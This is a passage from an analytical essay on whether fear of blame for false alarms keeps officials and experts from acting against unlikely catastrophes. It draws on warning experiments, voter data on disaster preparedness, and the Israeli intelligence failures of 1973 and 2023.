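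These were ordinary citizens who could do little about nuclear war, and a head of government can do much more. Rendall's main example of a leader who did try to transform international relations is Mikhail Gorbachev. His overtures to the West came partly from deep concern about nuclear war and partly from the Soviet Union's economic problems, so even this case does not isolate the effect of that concern. Self-preservation is most likely to replace blame as a motive when leaders think that the danger is close and that their own decision would make a large difference.

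### Survivors, smaller disasters and blame in advance

Most catastrophes would leave plenty of people alive to assign blame. Phillips-Robins's definition of "catastrophic" starts at tens of millions of deaths, and a disaster that killed 80 million would leave about 99% of humanity alive. This is a good answer to an inaction argument that rests on extinction alone, but a weaker answer to the problem of limited penalties. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that an AI disaster could bankrupt the companies responsible and exceed any plausible insurance, even if humans remained in control and the courts still worked. Survivors can make sure that somebody pays, but they can't ensure that the threat of paying was enough of a deterrent beforehand.

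A smaller disaster may also come before a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts use such cases to punish companies for creating risks too large to insure. If an AI system did harm that its developer could pay for, and the same failure could have led to a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages as well as compensation.

Suppose a company's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, which is more than the company could pay. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. An extra $1 billion penalty for that accident would raise the company's expected payment by $100 million, matching the expected harm. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 1 in 100, the extra penalty would have to be $10 billion, which the company might also be unable to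 pay.

Weil acknowledges that the proposal fails if no smaller accident is likely to come first. In his review of Posner's book, Wiener gives examples of catastrophes that might arrive without gradual warning, including an asteroid impact and an attack with an engineered pathogen. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil expects liability to have little influence on government officials, since the law shields many governments from lawsuits and officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. The equivalent for officials would be losing their jobs over a small disaster because it could have been a large one. This reply therefore works for dangers that cause smaller failures first, if people punish those failures for what they could have become.

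Blame can also come before any disaster, as when the police stop a drunk driver who has not yet hit anyone. Such blame could deter a person from risking extinction, because it does not depend on survivors. But while the police can test a driver's breath against a legal limit, most novel catastrophic risks have no agreed measure, so critics have to persuade the public that a danger is real while the people they accuse deny it.

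The public is at least open to persuasion. Coleman and colleagues found that when Americans in one sample considered the question on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the highest priority of governments and society. Participants in another American sample thought governments were better able to reduce the risk than companies, social movements or individuals. But agreeing in a survey is very different from voting a government out, and extinction fell to sixth place when Americans ranked it against everyday problems. Rendall notes that even in mid-2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived discussion of nuclear war, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

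Wiener finds that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers. Specialists are therefore more likely than voters to assign blame before a catastrophe happens. Such blame may matter to a scientist or company leader who wants the respect of colleagues, but it threatens a politician less. Rendall observes that a warning can seem alarmist or tasteless when everyone else is ignoring the threat, so specialists who speak out also take a risk.

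## Experiments on the fear of blame for warning

Officials usually learn about a novel danger from a scientist or adviser. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear of blame keeps such people quiet. Their working paper, which covers ten studies with 5,342 participants, finds that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large dangers, because they expect others to call them alarmist and hold them responsible for wasted money if nothing happens.

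This reluctance also weakens the accountability reply, which depends on warnings being recorded in memos and minutes. If no adviser writes a memo, investigators will find nothing, and an official who waited can truthfully say that nobody raised the danger. Advisers' fear therefore lowers *s*, the chance that blame for a miss reaches the official.

### Warning under one's own name

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions of people. Even if it killed only two million, the vaccine would cost about $100,000 per expected death prevented, so the public had good reason to want the warning.

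Half the participants were told that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. Both groups heard that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously, while average concern about blame was 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously. Publicity made participants less willing to warn, but their average was still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards warning even in public.

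In another study, Caviola and colleagues asked 539 Americans to imagine a storm. Some were told it had a 1% chance of causing 100 million deaths, and the rest that it had a 99% chance of causing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. Participants would warn of the storm under their own names unless they gave up a quarter of a month's income to do so anonymously. When the storm was unlikely, they were more willing to pay for anonymity (an average of 3.67 against 3.24) and more afraid of blame (4.39 against 3.65).

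The average fear of blame differed by less than a point between these last two groups, even though the chance of a false alarm was 99% for one and 1% for the other. If people feared only false alarms, those warning of a near-certain storm should have had almost nothing to worry about. Some of their concern probably had another source, such as a dislike of bringing bad news.

In a Chinese version of the storm study, the 381 participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or not. They were also particularly concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that a more collectivist culture may explain this, but did not test this explanation.

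The same pattern appeared among people whose work involves such decisions. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article warning of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The policymakers favored anonymity somewhat more for the unlikely loss, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.14 for the likely one. Higher numbers therefore seem to mean a preference for signing the article, and if so, most policymakers in both groups would apparently still have signed.

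Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers considered two dangers from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely danger than for warning of the likely one (3.56 versus 2.96).

Such worries have some basis, since even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the danger had not appeared.

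### Blame for staying silent

Most of these studies measure the blame people expect in an imagined situation, not the blame they would receive. The main results also do not show whether people fear blame for warning more than blame for staying silent, which matters for the dispute about inaction.

In some of the scenarios, silence carried no risk. The local policymakers imagined that they alone knew about the threat to revenue, so nobody could later have shown that they kept it to themselves. They also could choose only whether to sign, not whether to stay silent. A lone scientist with a private worry may be in a similar position, but an official who has received three briefings on a danger is not. In the inequality *p* × *s* × *M* > *F*, the studies are evidence that people expect *F* to be above zero, but they provide little evidence about *s* × *M*, the expected blame for not warning of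 a danger that proves real.

Warning is also a smaller step than ordering a precaution. The imagined virus expert recommends a vaccine, and someone else decides whether to spend the $10 billion. The official who makes that decision can expect more blame than the expert if the spending proves unnecessary, but may also face more blame for wrongly refusing it. The experiments can't show which increase is larger.

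By contrast, the studies by McGraw and colleagues measured blame for attacks that the government failed to prevent, but had no condition in which it took precautions against an attack that never came. One of the studies does suggest that people give priority to preventing the attacks for which they would most blame the government. In that study, 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is to weigh probabilities against consequences, completed a survey. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 terrorist attacks, others rated how likely the attacks were, and everyone then rated how much priority each should have in the budget. On average, budget priority correlated more strongly with blame (0.63) than with likelihood (0.23).

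But the analysts may not have been trying to avoid blame. In a later sample of 115 adults, the link between blame and budget priority was no longer significant once McGraw and colleagues controlled for the severity of the attacks. People may just want to prevent the worst attacks, which are also the ones they would blame the government for most. Either motive would favor precautions against an unlikely catastrophe, as long as people can picture it as vividly as a terrorist attack.

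### The first person to warn

Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more willing to warn of an unlikely danger if others have already done so, since they would not take all the blame for a mistake. They are also more willing when there is objective evidence. An astronomer who reports an asteroid that anyone can see through a telescope asks for less trust than an expert whose estimate depends on a long chain of argument.

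The first person to warn therefore has the most to lose, but can also make the most difference. Suppose ten scientists share a worry. One will speak up alone, another will follow once one colleague has spoken, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will warn the public. But if the second scientist waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first will speak. The public will then hear from one scientist who seems like a crank, instead of from ten experts, even though the scientists' beliefs about the danger are almost the same in both cases.

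In a simulation by Caviola and colleagues, people who thought the danger especially likely or cared less about their reputations started a cascade of this kind. They think this is one reason public letters with many signatures can work, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made it easier for others to warn about AI.

Scientists who warn of novel dangers may also have to defend an unconventional theory. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, points out that data on such dangers are scarce, so identifying one requires speculation. Colleagues may disapprove of the speculation as well as the pessimism. Price compares the problem to cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Scientists who take that claim seriously also risk their reputations.

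*The Black Hole Case* (2009) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. A physicist with private doubts who expected to be ignored would have had much to lose by objecting and nothing to gain. If the physicist instead expected to get the collider shut down, they would have expected blame for ruining the best opportunity in a generation, even if the danger was real, because a shutdown would leave the question unanswered. The article presents this as a plausible account of the incentives, but it is not evidence that any physicist kept quiet.

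Interviews provide some evidence that scientists stay silent, though the evidence is not specifically about false alarms. In *Public backlash against science communicators*, every participant described or suspected cases in which scientists had censored themselves. Some scientists had abandoned a contested subject, while others had only declined certain interviews, and several later returned to public debate. Participants also noticed that the most visible scientists tend to be those who can tolerate hostility. These scientists might be willing to give the first warning, but that willingness doesn't indicate whether they are right.

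Forecasters fear for their reputations too. One interviewee in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) said that people always blame the forecaster when things go wrong. This could discourage reassuring forecasts as much as alarming ones. Another pointed out that people whose income depends on alarmed donors can lose money and status when a forecast calms those donors. Such people may find it safer to keep warning.

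### Public tolerance of false weather warnings

Four days after Hurricane Irene, McGraw told NPR that people resent an exaggerated hurricane warning less than a false assurance of safety. His view seems to conflict with the evidence from *Crying wolf*. Some people thought the government had overreacted to Irene, while others thought it had done too little.

*Crying wolf* lacks the comparison he makes, but his is an expert's judgment about hurricanes, not a result of his experiments on terrorism. Howard Kunreuther, one of his coauthors, gave a reason why warnings might be the safer choice. Before a disaster, people often assume it won't happen to them and neglect to buy insurance or strengthen their houses. Afterwards they feel that someone should have helped them, and so have a reason to blame the government.

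In one five-year period, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms, and the warning service could hardly have continued if each one had brought heavy penalties. But people can tolerate a forecaster's false alarms and still stop listening to the warnings. Besides the link between false alarms and deaths described earlier, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio reduced deaths by 4% to 11% over the period it covers. False alarms affected casualties about as much as how much notice people received.

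People may not know how often warnings are wrong. In tornado-prone areas, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict what residents thought the rate was, but it did predict how they responded to warnings. The evidence on hurricanes is more reassuring, as most people who evacuate needlessly seem willing to do so again.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory study of false alarms. Students played managers who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer aid, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the aid recommended salting. The temperature fell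 to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Risk at which the aid recommended salt | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice (1.00 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the most cautious aid least, even though it never missed a freeze. They gave the least cautious aid, which missed 11 of 18 freezes, about the highest rating, but its advice had no overall influence on what they did. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect of additional false alarms as significant but moderate. A miss also did very little harm, since it led only to an icy road in a game. The experiment shows that false alarms can damage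 trust when misses do little harm, but not that they would do so after a disaster.

In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, participants who had received many false alarms spent less on protection when a warning came. Those who had experienced many missed alarms spent more on protection even when there was no warning.

Repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore a warning entirely. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, sirens that warn of a dam failure have gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents, but nobody came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

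None of this research measures blame directly. It tests whether people trust or obey the next warning, not whether they would punish the person who gave the last one. Residents can ignore a siren without consequence until the dam breaks, but taxpayers have to pay for a $10 billion vaccine program, so they may be more inclined to look for someone to hold responsible. Finding out whether officials have lost their jobs over false alarms would require career records.

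### Stating the odds

People who warn of a danger can partly protect themselves from blame by stating its probability. Caviola and colleagues found that when a danger had not appeared, people judged a warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had said how likely the danger was.

This protection could also be abused, as worldspiritsockpuppet notes in *how much should the ideal person*. Someone who always says that a disaster is unlikely can raise any number of alarms without ever being clearly wrong. The blog post proposes recording people's predictions and scoring them.

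Scoring works well for weather forecasters but would be slow for anyone who warns of rare dangers. Suppose an expert gives 20 separate warnings, each with a stated probability of 5%. Even if every estimate is correct, there is a 36% chance that none of the dangers appears. That chance falls below 5% only after about 60 such warnings. An expert on novel catastrophes may give only a handful in a lifetime, so the public could learn very little from an unbroken run of false alarms.

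Stating the odds can also help the listener. In the road-salting experiment, students who saw the probability of freezing along with the advice trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions than those who saw the advice alone. But in an earlier version without the advice, students who saw the probabilities were less likely to salt at risks of 17% to 23%, although salting was worthwhile from 17% upwards. An adviser who says "only 5%" may escape blame for a false alarm while making it easier for the official to do nothing.

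Caviola and colleagues propose two other protections for experts. One is a system for publishing warnings anonymously, with the warner's evidence and expertise but not their name. The other is a routine requirement that experts list every danger they see, so that anyone who gives a warning is answering a question. Both would leave a record that officials had received the warning, which would keep *s* high.

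McGraw and colleagues suggest fixed terms or lifelong appointments for officials who set counterterrorism policy. These would protect officials after a false alarm as well as after a missed threat, so they might help whichever error officials fear being blamed for more. But, as in Benoît and Dubra's model, someone whose job is safe whatever happens has less reason to investigate dangers carefully.

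### Familiar and unfamiliar dangers

People seem to tolerate mistaken hurricane warnings, even though participants in *Crying wolf* expected to be blamed for mistaken warnings. Familiarity might explain the difference. Hurricanes return every year, and people know what one can do. Satellite images show that the storm is real even if it turns away, and several agencies usually warn of it at once. Participants in *Crying wolf* were more willing to warn when they had objective evidence and when others were warning too. The first scientist to warn of an unprecedented danger may have no objective evidence and may be warning alone.

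But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Local politicians routinely worry about lost revenue, yet the policymakers' preference for anonymity was still stronger when the loss was unlikely. Storms are also familiar, although no storm on record has killed anywhere near 100 million people. The residents of Carnation stopped responding to the siren even though they knew what it meant.

The cost of the precaution may also matter. A hurricane warning is inexpensive to issue and leaves residents to decide what to do, whereas the imagined virus expert asked the public to spend $10 billion. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the familiarity of the danger and the cost of the precaution independently. Participants would judge an official who acted needlessly and another who waited too long, and say which one they would dismiss.

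## What elections and surveys show about rewards for prevention

If the inaction argument is right, voters will give elected officials little or no credit for spending public money on defenses that prevent floods. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this on American presidential elections in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* and found that voters rewarded the president's party for helping people after disasters but not for preparing beforehand. Yet in later surveys, most Americans said they would put prevention first.

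### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They divided the spending into relief, which came after a disaster and went mostly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, which came in advance and funded work such as flood control or hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

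Counties that receive a lot of disaster money may differ from others in ways that also affect how they vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore looked at changes within each county over time, and removed the effect of anything that affected the whole country in a given election, such as the economy. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there had been higher over the previous three years.

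Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The margin of error for the same increase in preparedness spending ranges from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.1.

This supports the premise that prevention earns little credit, but it is not evidence that voters blame officials for it. Presidents who spent money on preparedness gave up mainly the votes they could have won by spending it on relief, at about $27,000 a vote. The data also could not show much about whether voters blamed officials for the cost. Preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism, never exceeded $1.59 per person over the three years before an election, so few taxpayers would have noticed it. And because taxpayers everywhere shared the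 cost, comparing counties would not show whether the country as a whole resented it.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 in damage. They reach this figure in three steps:

1. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% rise cost $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the rise saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar.
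3. Flood defenses go on saving money in later cycles, but they wear out. Healy and Malhotra assume 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which makes each cycle's savings worth about a third less than those of the cycle before. In today's money the savings are about $5.00, $3.40, $2.30 and so on, which add up to roughly $15.

The result is an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, reports expert estimates of $4 to $15 saved per dollar spent. Even at $4, the government was passing up a very good investment.

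Healy and Malhotra also looked for the reason that preparedness won no votes. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within a single term, which counts against the explanation that the benefits came only after the president had left. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Who received the money did seem to matter, since voters rewarded the president's party for relief paid directly to individuals but not for relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may have been responding more to whether individuals received money than to whether the government acted before or after the disaster.

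A recent catastrophe can change what voters support, at least for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved a measure that included $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In New Orleans in late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions were not identical, but the drop is too large for the difference in wording to explain all of it.

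### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short object that voters may want prevention even if they don't reward it in elections. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023.

The 2021 survey included a reminder that more disaster spending might mean higher taxes. When respondents had to choose a priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

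Gilens and colleagues checked whether people had simply agreed with something that sounded sensible. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. They later presented arguments for each priority. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had also read the arguments for relief. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

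Respondents also said how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. In others, the governor had refused to spend more, to avoid the tax increases and cuts. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Prevention spending raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

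So people who know that an official paid for prevention say they would reward it, even at a cost to themselves. The survey also gives some evidence against the model in which rational voters punish prevention because they suspect the official's motives, since respondents did not find the risk of corruption a particularly strong reason to prefer relief. But they were judging prevention in general rather than a specific case, such as a governor awarding a contract to a friend.

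Real votes on prevention suggest the same thing, though there are few of them. Gilens and colleagues found 12 statewide ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%) that state legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures put to voters this way over a similar period. One more defeat would have put preparedness slightly below the average. Some of the votes also followed disasters, when support was probably unusually high. And because voters read a description of a project and decide whether to fund it, the results show whether they want prevention but not whether they will remember the politicians who proposed it.

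Voters seem less enthusiastic about prevention when the same money could go to victims. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino note that this is significantly below half, and they treat voters' reluctance as one possible reason that governments prepare too little. Gilens and colleagues read the same figure as strong support for prevention, because the government's actual share is far lower. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, so preparedness received roughly 3% of the total.

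The second reading is more useful for judging what voters would tolerate from politicians. A government could have multiplied spending on preparedness several times before reaching the split that the median respondent wanted. But people with no firm view may divide a budget near the middle, so the 48% may not be a precise measure of what respondents wanted.

Bechtel and Mannino also told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness from $44 million to about $49 million. The increase was modest given the size of the claimed savings, which suggests that ignorance of the savings is not the main limit on support.

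### Why popular prevention can go unrewarded

Voters cannot reward an official for work they have never heard of. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a stronger levee may get a short report in a local paper. Even if prevention is 3.3 times as effective as relief at winning over voters who hear about it, as in the imaginary governor's race, it will earn fewer votes if its audience is less than about 30% as large. For example, if 60% of voters hear about the relief, at least about 18% must hear about the prevention for it to earn as many votes.

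Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues' review of this work, the public thought their states should spend about six times as much on each, while legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

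These legislators could misjudge what voters want and still be right about what wins elections, because prevention will bring in few votes if few people hear about it, however much they value it. Politicians who see this have little reason to publicize prevention, so most voters still don't hear about it. An official who advertised a prevention project might do better than past elections suggest.

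A little evidence suggests that voters reward prevention. In the late 1990s the federal government ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in planning for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, then the president's party, was 1.9% more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. They warn that they could not rule out other differences between the counties as the cause.

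Publicity can also change what officials do. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered flooding caused by failed infrastructure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. This fits the accountability reply, since the officials responded to press coverage, but the coverage came only after a visible failure.

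Lack of publicity may not be the whole explanation. Clearing debris after a storm is easy to see, yet it won no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data. People can also sincerely prefer prevention and still vote on other things, most of which the imaginary governor's race left out. Respondents knew whether they had voted for the governor before and what the governor had done about disaster spending, but a real governor also has a party, an opponent and a record on jobs and schools.

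### Disaster deaths and leaders' time in office

Elections also provide evidence about how voters punish failures to prevent disasters, though the results depend on which harms researchers measure. Healy and Malhotra found that damage to property and crops had no significant effect on the vote for the president's party. Deaths seem to affect the vote more.

*Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2012) used international disaster records to study protests and how long political leaders stayed in office. In democracies, a disaster alone made little difference to either, but when many people died, there were more protests and leaders lost office sooner. In autocracies, disasters themselves threatened leaders, and the number of deaths had little effect.

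Quiroz Flores and Smith attribute the difference to whose support a leader needs. An autocrat can keep power by paying off a small group of supporters, while a democratic leader needs the backing of a large part of the public and cannot keep power by protecting only a few friends from an earthquake. They argue that democratic leaders prepare better because they expect to be penalized for deaths, and that fewer people die in disasters in democracies as a result.

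This finding supports the accountability reply. Leaders can't stop earthquakes, but building codes and rescue services can reduce deaths. A penalty that rises with deaths therefore gives leaders a reason to prepare, whereas preparing would do little to protect their jobs if voters punished them equally for every earthquake. That reason may still be too weak, since democracies can prepare better than autocracies and still spend far less than would be worthwhile.

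Ahlerup's *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover* (2013) covers 212 elections in 58 countries with directly elected leaders. More disasters made a change of governing party more likely, but not in highly democratic countries. Since Ahlerup counted disasters rather than deaths, this is consistent with Quiroz Flores and Smith's finding that democratic leaders can stay in office after a disaster as long as few people die.

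Ahlerup also found that disasters were less likely to bring down coalition governments. He suggests that voters find it harder to decide whom to blame when several parties govern together. If so, sharing power lowers *s*, the chance that blame for a miss reaches the decision-maker. Countries with coalitions may differ from others in other ways, but a Houston study he cites supports the same idea. After a flood in 2001, voters were willing to punish the mayor if they held the local government responsible for poor preparation.

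### From flood defenses to emergency orders

All this evidence concerns familiar hazards. Past losses help officials make the case for preparing, and Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about such losses can increase support. In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) argues that governments do prepare when the state is capable and its ruling elites are motivated, and that past exposure to hazards can motivate them. A novel danger has caused no past losses, so officials who prepare for it should expect less support than those who build levees. The difference may be smaller than it seems, however, because Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who had not.

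The burden of acting matters more. A preparedness program that costs each taxpayer a dollar or two gives nobody a strong reason to complain, while an order that closes an industry puts particular people out of work. Nicholas Short, a researcher on the 2021 and 2023 surveys, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* that voter backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain what it will prevent. An emergency order against a disputed danger may meet none of these conditions. *F*, the blame for acting when nothing visible follows, is therefore probably much larger for such an order than the election results for preparedness suggest.

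Those results could be misleading even about spending. Politicians who expected an expensive program to anger voters would have avoided it, so the data would not show how voters would have reacted. This is another reason not to infer from cheap, uncontroversial programs that voters would forgive expensive ones.

The public knows who issued an emergency order to close factories. If the danger then proves real and the order visibly limits the harm, the leader could receive far more credit than the builder of a levee. But leaders who act against unlikely dangers are seldom proved right in this way. The survey respondents who favored the imaginary governor were never told how the spending turned out, so their answers cannot show whether support would survive a false alarm.

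The evidence on misses is mixed. A novel catastrophe could kill far more people than most earthquakes or floods, so if democratic voters punish leaders for deaths, they would severely punish a leader who was in office when it struck. But floods and earthquakes strike somewhere every year, so most leaders have to answer for some while in office, whereas a more distant danger may not strike until a successor has taken over.

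## Careers after missed warnings and after false alarms

Officials can lose their jobs long before the next election if a superior dismisses them, an inquiry recommends their removal, or their party abandons them. If the accountability reply is right, officials who neglected a sound warning will usually have lost their jobs, and those who raised a false alarm will usually have kept theirs.

Research comparing crises suggests a less regular pattern. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) drew on fifteen cases and described the aftermath of a crisis as a contest between rival accounts of what happened and who was responsible. Officeholders and their critics all try to escape blame, and some politicians come out stronger than they went in. If so, the penalty depends partly on whose account wins. Quiroz Flores and Smith found that disaster deaths shorten democratic leaders'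 time in office, but this is an average, and two leaders with the same death toll may fare very differently.

### The Yom Kippur War

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. More than 2,000 Israelis died in the war. Within seven weeks Israel had set up a commission of inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court.

The Agranat Commission (1974) found that Israeli military intelligence had received many warnings in the days before the 1973 attack. Analysts explained them away because they believed in "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise, and the day before the war they still rated the probability of war as "low" or even "lower than low". Their chief, Eli Zeira, had promised the army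 enough notice to call up its reserves, but it got less than ten hours.

In the spring of that year, David Elazar, the army's Chief of Staff, had put his forces on an expensive alert although Zeira thought war unlikely, and no attack came. Elazar kept his post, but a false alarm can still reduce an official's influence, and Zeira now looked like the better judge. When troops massed again in the fall, Zeira again thought war unlikely.

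The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Arye Shalev, and Elazar. Its members thought Elazar should have asked for a partial call-up at the start of the week and a large one by October 5, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear". As the accountability reply predicts, Elazar lost his post for failing to take a costly precaution against a danger his own experts considered unlikely.

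The commission cleared the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, on the ground that a reasonable minister did not have to order more precautions than the General Staff had recommended. The same mistaken assessment that ended Zeira's career therefore protected Dayan's. In his letter of resignation, Elazar complained that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria.

Prime Minister Golda Meir received praise for ordering a full call-up on the morning of the attack. According to the news agency JTA, Dayan had recommended only a partial call-up. She still eventually lost her job. Fischer and Tsoref (2024) note that voters returned her government to office in December 1973, after the war but before the commission reported.

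The commission published its findings on April 1, 1974. According to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, many Israelis could not see why the generals should go while the ministers stayed. Demonstrators gathered outside Meir's office, and letters urged her to dismiss Dayan. She announced her resignation on April 10. The CIA's *Israel* (1974), a note from the following day, attributed her resignation to a split in her own political alliance over who should take political responsibility for the failures, a question the commissioners had deliberately left to the politicians.

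An official finding in Meir's favor did not keep her in office, which supports the accountability reply. But her party stayed in power under Yitzhak Rabin, and Dayan was back in government as foreign minister by 1977.

Meir's decisions before the war also show that leaders can have other reasons to wait. On the morning of the attack, she rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first. According to Israel State Archives records, she told ministers that if Israel had started the war, it might have received no help from the United States. Losing that help would have harmed the country whatever happened to her career.

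### Fifty years later

Israel suffered a similar failure on October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out.

Aharon Haliva, Israel's chief of military intelligence, announced his resignation in April 2024, and Herzi Halevi, the military's Chief of Staff, announced his in January 2025. Both accepted responsibility for failing to prevent the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Ronen Bar, who ran the domestic security service, left in June 2025 after the government, citing a loss of trust, had tried to dismiss him. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu stayed in office, and his government resisted calls for an independent inquiry like the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failures before the 1973 war.

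Voters had to wait three years to judge Netanyahu. In the October 2026 election, his bloc won 53 of parliament's 120 seats, down from a peak of 68 in the previous parliament, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). But his party, Likud, remained the largest. *Netanyahu survives another day with unexpectedly clear backing of Israeli Jews* (Scheer, Ayyub and Obeid, 2026) reported the day after the vote that a clear majority of Jewish Israelis had supported him. His bloc fell short of a majority of seats partly because Arab parties won 19, a record according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026).

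The president then asked Gadi Eisenkot, a former Chief of Staff, to form a government after 67 lawmakers recommended him (Azulay, 2026, *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*). On December 6 Eisenkot told the president that he had succeeded (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates*), but parliament had not yet approved his government, which would rely on Arab parties.

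If parliament approves it, Netanyahu will have lost power at the first election after the attack. That loss may be the heavy penalty that the accountability reply predicts, but we can't tell from the vote how much of it was due to the missed warning, because Israelis were also judging three years of war and everything else his government had done. Any penalty also came much later than Meir's. She allowed an inquiry within weeks, and its findings brought her down within six months of the war.

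### The attacks of September 11, 2001

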